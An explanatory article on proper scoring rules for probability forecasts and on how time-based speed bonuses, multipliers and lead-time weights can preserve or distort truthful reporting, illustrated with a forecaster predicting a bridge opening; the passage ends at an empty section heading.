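# Adding speed bonuses to proper scoring rules, and when truthful reporting survives

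## What is a proper scoring rule, and how can speed be added to it?

A scoring rule is a formula that assigns a number to a probability forecast based on what later happened. Meteorologists use scoring rules to compare weather forecasts, organizers of forecasting tournaments to rank entrants and divide prizes, and statisticians to fit models. A rule is *proper* if a forecaster can't raise her expected score by reporting a probability other than the one she believes. Glenn Brier proposed a quadratic score for weather forecasts in 1950, and I. J. Good proposed a logarithmic one in 1952. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, trace the word "proper" to a 1968 paper by Winkler and Murphy.

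People who pay for forecasts often want them early, so they make the reward depend partly on when the forecaster answers. The part of the reward that depends on timing is a *speed term*. They use a proper scoring rule because it encourages honest forecasts, but a speed term can remove that incentive or preserve it, depending on details that seem minor at first.

### A forecaster who believes 0.7

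Suppose Ruth thinks there is a 0.7 probability that a new bridge will open to traffic before the end of the year. That probability is her *belief*, p. The number she hands in is her *report*, q, which may differ from p. The *outcome*, y, is 1 if the bridge opens in time and 0 otherwise. Whoever pays Ruth sees q at once and y eventually, but never sees p, so the payment can depend only on the report and the outcome.

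The obvious scheme is to pay Ruth the probability she gave to what happened: q if the bridge opens, 1 − q if it doesn't. This is the *linear reward*. It looks fair, since a forecast nearer the truth earns more. Averaged over the two outcomes, at the probabilities Ruth believes, it comes to

pq + (1 − p)(1 − q).

Papakonstantinou, Rogers and colleagues (2010), in *Mechanism Design for the Truthful Elicitation of Costly Probabilistic Estimates*, differentiate this expression with respect to the report q and get 2p − 1. This slope doesn't depend on q, so the best report is always at one end of the scale. For Ruth the slope is 0.4. An honest 0.7 earns her 0.58 on average, while claiming to be certain earns 0.7. A forecaster whose belief is below one half does best by reporting 0. The *Scores FAQ* of Metaculus, a large forecasting website, uses the example of predicting whether a fair die will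 land on six. The honest answer, about 17%, averages 0.72 under the linear reward, while an answer of 5% averages 0.8. The linear reward is the standard example of an *improper* rule.

### The Brier and log rewards

Brier's rule repairs this by squaring the error. Written as a reward, so that higher is better, it is

1 − (q − y)².

Ruth's expected reward is then p[1 − (1 − q)²] + (1 − p)[1 − q²]. Its derivative with respect to q is 2p(1 − q) − 2(1 − p)q, which simplifies to 2(p − q). This is positive when her report q is below her belief p and negative when it is above, so the expected reward has a single peak at q = p. If Ruth's belief is 0.7 and she reports it, she earns 0.91 when the bridge opens and 0.51 when it doesn't, or 0.79 on average. If she reports 0.9 instead, the average falls to 0.75.

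Dawid and Musio (2014), in *Theory and Applications of Proper Scoring Rules*, give the general cost of such a misreport. They define the Brier score as a penalty, (q − y)², where lower is better. With the sign turned round, their result is that the expected reward equals

1 − p(1 − p) − (p − q)².

The first part depends only on what Ruth believes. The last part, (p − q)², is what she loses by reporting something else. If she shades her report by 0.01, she loses only 0.0001, so a small outside incentive can make the shading worthwhile.

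The *log reward* is the natural logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened, which is ln q if the bridge opens and ln(1 − q) if it does not. It is never above zero, and equals zero only if the forecaster was certain and right. The expected reward is p ln q + (1 − p) ln(1 − q). Papakonstantinou and colleagues show that its derivative with respect to q is (p − q) / [q(1 − q)]. The denominator is positive for any report strictly between 0 and 1, so the derivative is again positive when q is below p and negative when q is above p, and the expected reward peaks at q = p.

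Here the cost of misreporting is a quantity from information theory, the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*:

p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln[(1 − p)/(1 − q)].

Under the log reward, the expected loss from misreporting is the average of the logarithm of the believed probability divided by the stated probability, taken over the outcomes and weighted by the believed probabilities. It is zero when belief and report agree and positive otherwise. Unlike the Brier reward, the log reward penalizes errors towards certainty more than equal errors towards one half. Reports of 0.5 and 0.9 are equally far from Ruth's belief of 0.7, and each lowers her expected Brier reward by 0.04. Her expected log reward falls by about 0.08 if she reports 0.5 and about 0.15 if she reports 0.9. It falls by about 0.78 if she reports 0.99, and by an infinite amount if she reports 1, because she thinks there is a 30% chance of a reward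 of minus infinity. Metaculus, which bases its scores on the log reward, avoids infinite losses by restricting predictions on yes-or-no questions to the range from 0.1% to 99.9%.

Both rewards are *strictly proper*: the honest report earns more on average than any other. A *weakly proper* reward only guarantees that the honest report is among the best. An example in Gneiting and Raftery is the zero-one score, which for a yes-or-no question pays 1 if the forecaster put more than half of her probability on what happened and 0 if she put less than half there. Ruth expects 0.7 from it whether she reports 0.7, 0.51 or 1. She has no reason to lie and no particular reason to be honest either. (The vocabulary varies. Gneiting and Raftery use plain "proper" for the weak property, whereas Neyman's thesis *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) reserves the word for the strict one.)

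Definitions of the Brier score also differ in their constants. Some leave out the 1, and some add the squared errors for "yes" and "no", which doubles the penalty. The best report is the same in every version, because multiplying a strictly proper reward by a fixed positive number, or adding a fixed number to it, does not change which report has the highest expected reward.

All of this assumes that the forecaster cares only about her average reward, not its spread. Liu and Saona (2026), in *Proper and Optimal Scoring Rules for Risk-Averse Agents*, show how the result can fail otherwise. In their example, an analyst believes that a project will succeed with probability 0.75 and receives 100 times the Brier reward. An honest report pays 93.75 if the project succeeds and 43.75 if it fails, for an average of 81.25. A report of 0.5 pays 75 in either case, and a sufficiently cautious analyst will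 prefer the certain 75. Risk aversion can therefore cause dishonest reports even without a speed bonus.

### What better information is worth

An honest forecaster who believes an event has probability p expects a Brier reward of 1 − p(1 − p). This is lowest, at 0.75, when p is 0.5, and rises to 1 as p approaches 0 or 1. The curve is *convex*, meaning that a straight line between any two points on it lies above it. The expected log reward for an honest forecaster is also convex in p. It equals the negative of Shannon entropy, the usual measure of uncertainty in information theory.

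Because of this shape, a forecaster expects a higher reward if she can learn something relevant before she reports. Suppose an engineers' inspection of the bridge is due next month. Ruth thinks there is a 60% chance that it will raise her belief to 0.9 and a 40% chance that it will lower it to 0.4. (These must average out to her current belief of 0.7, since otherwise she should change her mind already.) With a belief of 0.9 she would expect a reward of 0.91, and with a belief of 0.4 she would expect 0.76. Weighted by their chances, these average 0.85. If she reports without the inspection she expects 0.79, so waiting for it raises her expected reward by 0.06. For the Brier reward, this gain always equals the average squared change in her belief.

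The bridge example illustrates a general result. Dawid and Musio state that the expected gain from observing some further quantity is never negative, and that under a strictly proper rule it is zero only when the quantity is statistically independent of the outcome. *Evaluating time-to-event forecasts under fixed-horizon right-censoring* (2026) cites a similar result by Holzmann and Eulert for comparing forecasters, which is that one with additional information, who uses it optimally, gets a better expected score than one without it. A strictly proper rule therefore encourages honesty and also gives the forecaster some reason to gather information.

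### Paying for speed

The first reason to reward speed is that forecasts are worth less the later they arrive. A flood warning that would be valuable two days ahead is worthless once the streets have flooded. *Aggregative Contingent Estimation (ACE)*, a research programme of the US intelligence agency IARPA, therefore aimed to improve the "timeliness" of intelligence forecasts as well as their accuracy and precision.

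Another reason to reward speed is that thinking takes time or computation. Papakonstantinou and colleagues consider forecasters who must run a large weather model to produce an estimate, and who need more resources to make it more precise. Someone who pays for the hours or the processors may want a quick answer even to a question that could wait. In quizzes and timed tests, the reason is often different, since the examiner may take a quick correct answer as a sign of ability.

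A designer can add a speed term to the reward in three basic ways. Here S(q, y) is the Brier or log reward, and t is the time when the forecaster reports.

An *additive bonus* is a separate payment on top of the score:

S(q, y) + b(t),

where b(t) shrinks as t grows. It might start at 0.2 and fall steadily to zero by the closing date.

A *speed multiplier* scales the score itself:

m(t) × S(q, y).

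*Time preference effects in forecasting* (Hoga and Lehmann, 2026) uses two convenient versions of the factor. With only two dates, it is 1 + r for the earlier date and 1 for the later. With continuous time, it is e^(−rt), which declines at a constant rate r. The factor comes from the forecaster's own impatience, and t is the date she gets her reward, not the date she reports. The factor is also applied to a penalty, not to a reward. But a designer who wants early reports could write the same factors into the payment.

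An *accuracy gate* pays the speed term only when the forecast turns out well:

S(q, y) + b(t) × A(q, y),

where A(q, y) is 1 if the forecast meets some standard of accuracy and 0 if it does not. Classroom quizzes are full of these. In KlickerUZH's *grading logic* (KlickerUZH is a quiz tool of the University of Zurich) a student who answers correctly gets up to 45 extra points by default, and the bonus falls to zero over the 20 seconds after the first correct answer. The quiz company Kahoot combines a gate with a multiplier. According to Kahoot's *How points work*, the points depend on the response time divided by the time allowed, and a player who picks even one wrong option gets nothing for the question. With probabilities the designer has to decide what "correct" means. The condition could be that the forecaster put more than half of her probability on what happened, or that her Brier reward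 came to at least 0.9.

The three forms can look almost interchangeable when a designer sets them to similar sizes. Suppose that, at the moment Ruth reports 0.7, an additive bonus would be worth 0.1, a multiplier would stand at 1.1, and a gate would release 0.1 if she put more than half of her probability on what happened. Her Brier reward then becomes:

| Speed term | Reward | Bridge opens | Bridge does not open |
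|---|---|---|---|
| None | S | 0.91 | 0.51 |
| Additive bonus | S + 0.1 | 1.01 | 0.61 |
| Speed multiplier | 1.1 × S | 1.001 | 0.561 |
| Accuracy gate | S + 0.1 × A | 1.01 | 0.51 |

Ruth gains 0.1 from the additive bonus whether or not the bridge opens. She gains 0.091 from the multiplier if the bridge opens and 0.051 if it does not. From the gate, she gains 0.1 if the bridge opens and nothing if it does not.

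### What to report, and when

Ruth chooses what number to report and when to report it, and a speed term can affect either choice. The derivations above concern only the number. They take her belief at the time of the report as given and show that reporting it honestly is best, whether it rests on a year of research or a glance at a headline.

So an honest report can still be a poor one. Ruth is honest if she answers 0.7 today, and also if she waits for the inspection and then answers 0.9 or 0.4, but the later answer is better. She could also wait, read everything, reach a belief of 0.9 and then report 0.99 because some feature of the reward makes exaggerating raise her expected reward. A forecast buyer wants to avoid both hasty and inflated answers, and the two problems need different remedies.

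Liu and Saona's model separates the two choices. The agent first decides whether to pay a fixed cost to see some evidence, then chooses a report, which need not match her belief. If she bought the evidence, her net payoff is the score minus the cost. Under a proper rule, reporting her belief honestly maximizes her expected score, but Liu and Saona point out that the rule may still pay too little to make the research worthwhile. In Ruth's case, suppose that getting the inspection results takes effort she values at 0.08. The results are worth only 0.06 to her, so she does without them and honestly reports 0.7. If the buyer doubles the Brier reward, the results are worth 0.12 and she gets them. Doubling the reward doesn't change the best report for any given belief, but it changes the belief she will hold when she reports.

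A speed term can also affect this decision by rewarding an early answer. Suppose the inspection results are free, but Ruth gets an extra 0.1 if she answers before they arrive. If she reports honestly, she then expects a score of 0.89 today and 0.85 next month, so she has good reason not to wait.

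## Which speed bonuses leave the honest report optimal?

Ruth gets the extra 0.1 for answering before the inspection whether she reports 0.7 or 0.9, so the bonus gives her a reason to hurry without giving her a reason to misstate her belief. Other speed bonuses do give her a reason to misstate it, sometimes without the designer noticing.

### Bonuses that do not depend on the report

Suppose the speed term is b(t), which depends only on the time of the report. If Ruth reports q at time t, she expects

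p·S(q, 1) + (1 − p)·S(q, 0) + b(t).

The last term is the same for every q, so it raises the expected reward of every report by the same amount. Under a strictly proper score, Ruth's belief is therefore still her only best report. She also chooses t, but whatever moment she picks, her best report is the belief she holds then.

The bonus may even depend on the outcome. Say that an early answer earns b₁ if the bridge opens and b₀ if it doesn't. Ruth expects

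p·b₁ + (1 − p)·b₀

from it, and this expression contains no q. If b₁ is 0.2 and b₀ is zero, the bonus is worth 0.14 to her on average, whether she reports 0.7, 0.2 or 1. (It can still affect when she answers, since it is worth more to someone who expects the bridge to open.)

The result is standard, although the literature rarely connects it with speed. Gneiting and Raftery note that a proper rule stays proper when one adds a function of the outcome alone. Boutilier (2011), in *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts*, includes an arbitrary constant for each outcome in the definition of the log rule, and *Truthful Elicitation of Imprecise Forecasts* (2025) does the same for the log and quadratic rules.

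So an agency could pay a larger bonus for early forecasts when a flood follows, as long as it pays the extra to everyone who answered early, including those who said a flood was unlikely. The proof doesn't cover a bonus paid only to those who warned of a flood, because that bonus depends on the report.

### A test for all other bonuses

Suppose the bonus B(q, y) can depend on both the report q and the outcome y, with the time held fixed for now. It leaves the honest report optimal at every size and with every strictly proper score if and only if it is at least weakly proper.

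For one half of the proof, suppose B is weakly proper. A forecaster who reports something other than her belief can't raise her expected bonus, and she lowers her expected score because the score is strictly proper. Her expected total therefore falls, however large the bonus is. Li, Hartline and colleagues (2022) use the same fact in *Optimization of Scoring Rules* when they note that mixing a tiny amount of a strictly proper rule into a weakly proper one makes the mixture strictly proper.

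For the other half, suppose that B is not weakly proper. Then for some belief p, reporting some other value q raises the expected bonus by an amount g > 0. Under the Brier reward, this lie lowers the expected score by (p − q)². If the designer multiplies the bonus by any number larger than (p − q)²/g, lying gives a higher expected total than honesty. She could instead divide the score by that number, which has the same effect and leaves the score strictly proper.

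The linear reward fails this test because it is improper. Suppose that a fast answer earns, on top of the Brier reward, 0.05 times the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. This bonus moves Ruth's best report from 0.7 to 0.71. The accuracy gate in the earlier table passes because it is a tenth of the zero-one score, which is weakly proper, but many other gates fail.

A bonus B(q) that depends only on the report, not on the outcome, is weakly proper only if it is the same for every report. A weakly proper bonus must pay someone who believes p at least as much for reporting p as for reporting q, so B(p) ≥ B(q). The same condition for someone who believes q gives B(q) ≥ B(p), so the two must be equal. Extra pay for bold forecasts, cautious forecasts, or forecasts that differ from the crowd's therefore can't be safe at every size unless it also depends on the outcome.

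### Savage's convexity condition

A bonus that fails the test can still be harmless in small amounts. Suppose a tournament cancels 30% of the Brier penalty for everyone who answers in the first week. The bonus is then 0.3(q − y)², which grows with the forecast's error. If Ruth believes 0.7, the bonus alone would lead her to report 0. But the total reward is 1 − 0.7(q − y)², a slightly flatter version of the Brier reward that is still strictly proper. The incentive for honesty disappears only if the tournament cancels the whole penalty. If the bonus were larger than the penalty, Ruth would do best to report 0.

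A condition that goes back to the mathematician Leonard Savage explains why. Let G(p) be the reward that an honest forecaster with belief p expects. Savage's result, in the form that Gneiting and Raftery give for yes-or-no questions, is that a rule is proper if and only if its two payments can be written as

S(q, 1) = G(q) + (1 − q)·G′(q) and S(q, 0) = G(q) − q·G′(q),

where G is convex and G′ is its slope. The rule is strictly proper if G is strictly convex, with no straight stretches.

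*Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* recommends a simple picture of these formulas as perhaps the best way to think about proper rules. The picture shows the curve G over the interval from 0 to 1 and its tangent at the reported probability. The tangent's height at 1 is the payment if the event happens, and its height at 0 is the payment if it doesn't. For the Brier reward, G(0.7) is 0.79 and the slope there is 0.4. The tangent's height is therefore 0.79 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.91 at 1 and 0.79 − 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.51 at 0, which are Ruth's two payments.

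If a forecaster believes p and reports q, their expected score is the height at p of the tangent to the curve at q. A convex curve never falls below its tangents, so no report has a higher expected score than the honest one, whose tangent touches the curve at p. If the curve bent downwards somewhere, nearby tangents would pass above it, and some dishonest reports would have a higher expected score than the honest one.

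Subtracting k times one proper rule from another subtracts k times its curve, and the result is strictly proper as long as the remaining curve is strictly convex. The second derivative of G measures how sharply the curve bends. For the Brier reward it is 2 everywhere, and for the log reward it is 1/[p(1 − p)], which is never less than 4. A log score therefore stays strictly proper with a bonus of minus k times the Brier reward for any k up to 2. Subtracting any positive multiple of the log reward from the Brier reward makes the rule improper, because the log curve's second derivative grows without limit near 0 and 1. Ruth could then report 1 and receive an infinite bonus if she turned out to be wrong.

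Pruss (2026) proves a shortcut for such cases in *A simple integral representation of single-event scoring rules*. If both rules are continuous at 0 and 1, their difference is proper exactly when its "yes" payment never falls as the report rises or, equivalently, when its "no" payment never rises, so the designer needs to check only one of the two. For the log reward minus k times the Brier reward, the "yes" payment has slope 1/q − 2k(1 − q), which is nonnegative for every report q exactly when k is at most 2, as before.

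### How far a small bonus moves the report

Most bonuses that depend on the report are neither proper nor the negative of a proper rule. Even a small bonus of this kind can reward misreporting, because a slight misreport barely lowers the expected score. If the expected bonus has any slope at the honest report, a small enough misreport in the direction that raises the bonus adds more to the expected bonus than it takes from the expected score.

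Write β(q) for the bonus that a forecaster with belief p expects if she reports q. Under the Brier reward, the slope of her total is 2(p − q) + β′(q). Setting it to zero gives

q = p + β′(q)/2.

The report moves by half the slope of the expected bonus. In the example with the linear reward, the slope for Ruth was 0.05 × 0.4 = 0.02, and half of this is the shift of 0.01. Under the log reward the same step gives q = p + q(1 − q)·β′(q), or roughly

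q ≈ p + p(1 − p)·β′(p)

when the shift is small. In general the shift is about the slope of the bonus divided by the curvature of G. With a slope of 0.1 and a belief of 0.7, the best report is 0.75 under the Brier reward and 0.72 under the log reward. Near 0 and 1 the log reward resists much more strongly. (The comparison is for a bonus of the same nominal size. Log rewards vary over a wider range, and a designer who scaled the bonus up to match would lose some of the advantage.)

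A bonus that jumps at a threshold can do more damage. Suppose fast reports of 0.8 or more earn an extra 0.01. Someone who believes 0.71 gives up 0.0081 of expected Brier reward by reporting 0.8 but gains 0.01, so this small bonus leads her to exaggerate by 0.09. Nobody will accept a loss of (p − q)² that exceeds the largest possible gain, so if the expected bonus varies by at most δ across reports, the misreport is at most the square root of δ.

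Boutilier proves a similar bound for a forecaster who has a stake in the decision based on her report. In his example, a mayor will move a ceremony from the park to a banquet hall if the forecast probability of rain is high enough, and the forecaster is related to the hall's owner. The mayor can restore honesty by paying a proper score minus the forecaster's gain from the resulting decision, and Boutilier shows that every payment that works has this form. If the mayor knows that gain only to within δ, the misreport can be as large as a multiple of the square root of δ divided by the curvature.

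The ratio of slope to curvature also appears in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023), which studies forecasts that influence the event itself, such as a published prediction of a bank run. It limits the gap between report and belief to the strength of the forecast's influence times the slope of G, divided by the curvature of G. Doubling the score doesn't tighten that limit, since slope and curvature both double. A speed bonus is easier to deal with because it is separate from the score. If the buyer pays ten times the Brier reward and leaves the bonus unchanged, a bonus with constant slope shifts the report a tenth as far.

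### When the time taken depends on the answer

The first proof treats t as fixed, so it covers a bonus b(t) only when t doesn't depend on the report q. If some answers take longer to give than others, t depends on q, and so does b(t), even though q doesn't appear in the formula.

Suppose Ruth has to explain her forecast in a few sentences before she can submit it, and a confident forecast takes less explaining. "The bridge is finished and the ribbon has been ordered" is quicker to write than a paragraph weighing the reasons on both sides. Say that the time saved makes the bonus worth, in effect,

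0.05·|2q − 1|,

which is zero for a report of 0.5 and 0.05 for a report of 0 or 1. Above one half its slope is 0.1, so under the Brier reward Ruth's best report is 0.75. She expects 0.8125 in total from this, against 0.81 from an honest 0.7. The published rules contain nothing but a Brier score and a clock.

The hidden bonus, 0.05·|2q − 1|, is convex but fails Savage's condition, which also requires the payments to be the heights of the tangents. A proper bonus with the same curve would pay 0.05 if the side the forecaster favoured came true and take away 0.05 if it didn't. The hidden bonus pays for confidence whichever side comes true, so the corollary about bonuses that ignore the outcome rules it out.

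Confident people tend to answer faster. *Errorless Irrationality* (2026), a modelling paper on how people learn categories, reports that the link is reliable and has been documented for more than a century. When experts judged 200 pairs of fingerprints for *Forensic Comparison and Matching of Fingerprints*, response time correlated at −0.59 with confidence and at 0.71 with how hard the experts found the pair.

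These correlations don't yet establish a hidden bonus. If an expert needs ten minutes to form a belief about a hard pair of prints, stating a higher confidence afterwards won't save any of that time. The report shifts only if a person with a given belief could save time by stating a different number. The time people take to pick a confidence rating after making their decision is therefore more relevant. Several earlier studies found that high ratings were quicker by this measure too, but Chen and Rahnev (2023), in *Confidence response times*, found in three large data sets that the quickest rating was the one used most often, whether high or low. If that carries over to forecasting, a bonus based on very fine differences in time would encourage people to give their habitual ratings, and a designer couldn't assume that it always favours high confidence.

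The same question comes up when the forecaster is a language model and the buyer measures speed by the length of its output. *The Cost of Reasoning* (2026) finds that, in models that answer questions about images, longer written reasoning goes with lower confidence. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026) finds that output length is a strong signal of confidence in all eight models tested on a set of mathematics problems. The signal scores between 0.838 and 0.929, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. On other kinds of task, the score falls in every model, by 0.079 to 0.220. To subtract the hidden bonus, following Boutilier, a buyer would need to know how length varies with the answer, and these results suggest that a curve fitted on one kind of question may not fit another.

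Breaking the link is usually easier. The buyer can stop the clock when the forecaster opens the answer form and give everyone the same short period to fill it in. Or she can measure time in days, so a few minutes of writing matter only close to midnight.

### Checking a scheme on a grid

A designer who doesn't trust her algebra can check a scheme numerically. She takes beliefs from 0.01 to 0.99 in steps of 0.01, reports from 0 to 1 in the same steps, and a list of possible reporting times. For each belief and time she computes

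p·[S(q, 1) + B(q, 1, t)] + (1 − p)·[S(q, 0) + B(q, 0, t)]

for every report, finds the report with the highest total, and flags the case if that report isn't the belief. If other reports tie with the belief, she notes that too, because the scheme is then only weakly proper at that point. With 30 possible times this comes to about 300,000 sums, which a laptop finishes in seconds. Oesterheld and colleagues ran a numerical search for the best report in their own setting, using the quadratic score, and found that errors of more than 5 to 10% were common.

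For the hidden bonus of 0.05·|2q − 1|, the best reports (worked out exactly and rounded to three places) are:

| Belief | Best report, Brier reward | Best report, log reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.45 or 0.55 | 0.475 or 0.525 |
| 0.6 | 0.65 | 0.623 |
| 0.7 | 0.75 | 0.720 |
| 0.9 | 0.95 | 0.908 |
| 0.97 | 1 | 0.973 |

Under the Brier reward nobody reports anything between 0.45 and 0.55, and everyone who believes 0.95 or more claims to be certain.

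The check can miss a problem in two ways. First, it can find a hidden link between the report and the time taken only if the designer enters the time as a function of the report. She may have to measure that function by timing people as they submit assigned numbers. Second, the grid can be too coarse. Under the Brier reward, a grid with steps of 0.01 misses any shift smaller than 0.005, and so any bonus whose expected slope is below 0.01. Running the check again with the bonus ten times as large will often reveal such a shift. A scheme that fails only with the enlarged bonus may still be sound, as the 30% refund is, but the designer should then find out how large the bonus can get before the honest report stops being optimal.

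### Risk aversion

These results hold for a *risk-neutral* forecaster, who cares only about her average total. A cautious forecaster may shade her report towards 0.5 under the Brier reward alone, and adding a speed bonus can change how much she shades it, even if the bonus is the same for every report and outcome. A prize for finishing first also breaks the risk-neutral assumption, because then only her rank counts.

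Suppose Ruth values money by its logarithm and has no other income. With the Brier reward alone, her best report for a belief of 0.7 is about 0.62. Adding a flat bonus of 1 raises it to about 0.66, because she is better off whichever outcome occurs and the gap between her two payments worries her less. The bonus brings her report closer to her belief in this case, but it would never change a risk-neutral forecaster's report. Liu and Saona point out that among risk-averse people who maximize expected utility, only those with *exponential utility* ignore a sum added to every outcome. Such people value an amount z as −e^(−θz), where θ measures how cautious they are.

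A bonus that depends on the outcome can change the best report even for these forecasters. Liu and Saona show how to build a score that is proper for a forecaster with a known θ. After each payment s is converted to e^(−θs), the results must be the tangents of a positive *concave* curve, whereas Savage's condition requires a convex one. Suppose Ruth has such a score with θ equal to 1, and an early answer earns her an extra 0.2 if the bridge opens. The bonus multiplies the weight she puts on that outcome by e^(−0.2), or about 0.82, and her best report drops from 0.7 to 0.66. Because the bonus already makes her better off if the bridge opens, she lowers her report to insure herself against it not opening.

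The buyer seldom knows θ. Liu and Saona cite Lambert's result that ordinary payments designed to work for people with many different attitudes to risk can generally reveal only which outcome the forecaster thinks more likely. The buyer can still learn exact probabilities by rewarding the forecaster with chances of winning a fixed prize. The speed bonus must then also be a chance of winning that prize. With a Brier reward of at most 1 and a bonus of at most 0.2, the buyer can divide the total by 1.2 and use the result as the probability of winning. If Ruth reports 0.7 and earns a bonus of 0.1, she has an 84% chance of the prize if the bridge opens and a 51% chance if it doesn't. Since she either wins the prize or doesn't, she wants the highest overall chance of winning it, however cautious she is, and an honest report gives her that.

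## When does multiplying a score by a speed factor change the best report?

A positive multiplier that varies only with the time of the report leaves the honest report optimal. When Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues (2015) say in *Forecaster's Dilemma* that multiplying a proper rule by a weight that isn't constant makes it improper, they mean a weight that varies with the outcome.

### One factor for both outcomes

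Suppose Ruth reports q at time t, when the multiplier m(t) is positive. She expects

p·m(t)·S(q, 1) + (1 − p)·m(t)·S(q, 0) = m(t)·[p·S(q, 1) + (1 − p)·S(q, 0)].

The bracket is her ordinary expected score, which is highest at q = p. The factor in front changes the maximum score but not the report that achieves it. With the Brier reward and a multiplier of 1.1, her best report is still 0.7, and her expected score rises from 0.79 to 0.869. The multiplier may affect when she answers, but once she has decided to answer, her best report is still p.

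The multiplier gives Ruth no reason to report more than 0.7, even though in the earlier table it gained her more if the bridge opened than if it didn't. A higher report would raise her payment if the bridge opens and lower it if the bridge stays closed, and the loss is larger than the gain once she weights both by their probabilities.

The multiplier does change how much expected reward a misreport loses, which under the Brier reward becomes m(t)·(p − q)². This matters if another incentive favors a different report. The linear bonus in the previous section moved Ruth's best report from 0.7 to 0.71. If the multiplier for a late report shrinks her Brier reward to a tenth and leaves that bonus unchanged, her best report is 0.8.

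The factor also has to be the same for every report Ruth could make at that moment. If a hidden link between confidence and speed effectively makes the multiplier 1 + 0.05·|2q − 1|, her best report is about 0.74.

### Zero and negative factors

A multiplier that falls linearly with time needs a stopping point. Suppose it is 1 − t/30, with t in days. On day 30 it reaches zero, so every report scores zero and Ruth's honest 0.7 ties with every other number. The rule is still weakly proper, but it gives her no reason to report carefully.

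If nobody has told the software to stop at zero, the factor on day 36 is −0.2. Ruth now expects

−0.2·[0.79 − (0.7 − q)²],

which improves as her report moves away from her belief. An honest 0.7 costs her 0.158 on average, while a report of 0, the worst forecast she could make, costs only 0.06. Anyone whose belief is below one half does best to report 1.

The problem is worse with the log reward, because a negative factor turns its unlimited penalty into an unlimited gain. Even within Metaculus's limits, Ruth would expect to earn about 0.97 by reporting 0.1%.

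The designer can avoid this by closing the question before the factor reaches zero, or by using a factor that never reaches zero, such as e^(−rt). A floor of about 0.2 is better still, because with a factor of 0.001 honesty is still the best strategy in theory, but forecasters lose almost nothing by lying.

### Different factors for the two outcomes

Now let the factor be w₁ if the event happens and w₀ if it doesn't, with both positive. The expected reward is

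p·w₁·S(q, 1) + (1 − p)·w₀·S(q, 0).

Divide this by W = p·w₁ + (1 − p)·w₀. Since W doesn't contain q, dividing by it can't change which report is best. The two coefficients now add up to 1, so the expression is the ordinary expected score of somebody whose belief is

p·w₁ / (p·w₁ + (1 − p)·w₀).

This is the *tilted belief*. Under a strictly proper score, that imaginary person does best by reporting it. Ruth faces the same sum, so she should report it too.

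Suppose a forecaster thinks "yes" has probability 0.4, and the weights are 1.5 for "yes" and 1 for "no". Her tilted belief is 0.6/(0.6 + 0.6) = 0.5. Under the weighted Brier reward, she expects 0.9 from reporting 0.5 and 0.888 from reporting 0.4. The weights multiply her odds by w₁/w₀ = 1.5, from 2:3 to 1:1. She therefore reports as if she had seen evidence that was 1.5 times as likely if the event were going to happen as if it were not.

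| Belief | Best report, w₁/w₀ = 1.1 | w₁/w₀ = 1.5 | w₁/w₀ = 2 | w₁/w₀ = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.109 | 0.143 | 0.182 | 0.526 |
| 0.4 | 0.423 | 0.500 | 0.571 | 0.870 |
| 0.7 | 0.720 | 0.778 | 0.824 | 0.959 |
| 0.9 | 0.908 | 0.931 | 0.947 | 0.989 |

These figures hold for every strictly proper score, including the Brier and log rewards. With an additive bonus, a buyer could shrink the misreport by paying more for the score. Paying more doesn't help here, because the weights scale whatever she pays. It also makes no difference whether the factor multiplies a reward or a penalty, since the two differ only by an amount that doesn't depend on the report.

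Hoga and Lehmann take the two-outcome result from a 1982 lemma by the statistician Dennis Lindley, and they point out that it only requires the factor to differ between two of the possible outcomes. The result also applies if the factor is still uncertain when Ruth reports. In that case, w₁ is the average factor she expects if the event happens, and w₀ is the average she expects if it doesn't. (Hoga and Lehmann use such an average for forecasters who would rather be paid sooner.) So a factor that Ruth can read off a clock as she submits doesn't change her best report, while one that somebody works out later leaves it unchanged only if she expects the same average whether or not the event happens.

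### Getting the belief back

If the buyer knows the weights, she can solve the formula for p:

p = q·w₀ / (q·w₀ + (1 − q)·w₁).

Correcting a report of 0.5 with weights of 1.5 and 1 gives 0.5/(0.5 + 0.75) = 0.4, which is the forecaster's true belief. But this assumes that she fully adjusted her report to the incentive. If she ignored the incentive and truthfully reported 0.4, the correction gives 0.31.

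Applying the tilt before scoring is safer. The buyer asks for the honest belief, computes the tilted belief from it, and scores that. A forecaster who believes 0.4 and reports it is scored as if she had said 0.5, which is the report she would have chosen herself. If she says 0.5 instead, the buyer scores 0.6 and her expected reward drops from 0.9 to 0.888.

In *Properization*, Brehmer and Gneiting (2018) show that the same trick makes almost any improper rule proper. Each belief only needs a best report under the old rule, which the organizer can then enter on the forecaster's behalf. But the resulting rule may be only weakly proper. For example, the linear reward turns into the zero-one score, which gives reports of 0.6 and 0.9 the same score. Outcome weights don't cause this problem if both are positive, because different beliefs then have different tilted beliefs.

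### Lead time before an event that may never come

A designer can unintentionally weight scores 1.5 times as heavily when the outcome is "yes" as when it is "no" by measuring speed as *lead time*, the interval between the forecast and the event. Lead time is the natural measure for a flood warning, since people need the hours before the water arrives. But if no flood comes, there is no lead time to measure, and the designer has to assign a value instead.

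Suppose Ruth reports at the end of June, and her Brier reward grows by 10% for each month between her report and the opening of the bridge. She thinks that if the bridge opens this year, it will open four months from now on average, so w₁ is 1.4. Her best report depends on what the designer does if it doesn't open by the end of December:

| If the bridge doesn't open | w₁ | w₀ | Ruth's best report |
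|---|---|---|---|
| No speed factor applies | 1.4 | 1 | 0.77 |
| The six months to the closing date count as lead time | 1.4 | 1.6 | 0.67 |
| The forecast goes unscored | 1.4 | 0 | 1 |

The same belief of 0.7 produces three different reports, and two of them err in opposite directions.

Correcting such reports afterwards is difficult because w₁ depends on when Ruth expects the bridge to open, which the buyer doesn't know. If Ruth expects a two-month wait, w₁ is 1.2 and she reports 0.74 under the scheme in the first row. A buyer who assumes 1.4 will convert that to 0.67.

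The designer can easily fix this in two ways. The first is to measure the time from the report to the closing date, whatever happens to the bridge. The factor is then 1.6 for both outcomes, and Ruth reports 0.7. The second is to keep lead time but add it to the score instead of multiplying by it. For example, if the bridge opens, the designer could add 0.1 per month of lead time to the score of everyone who had answered by then. This bonus doesn't change the best report because it doesn't depend on the probability reported.

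### The general theorem

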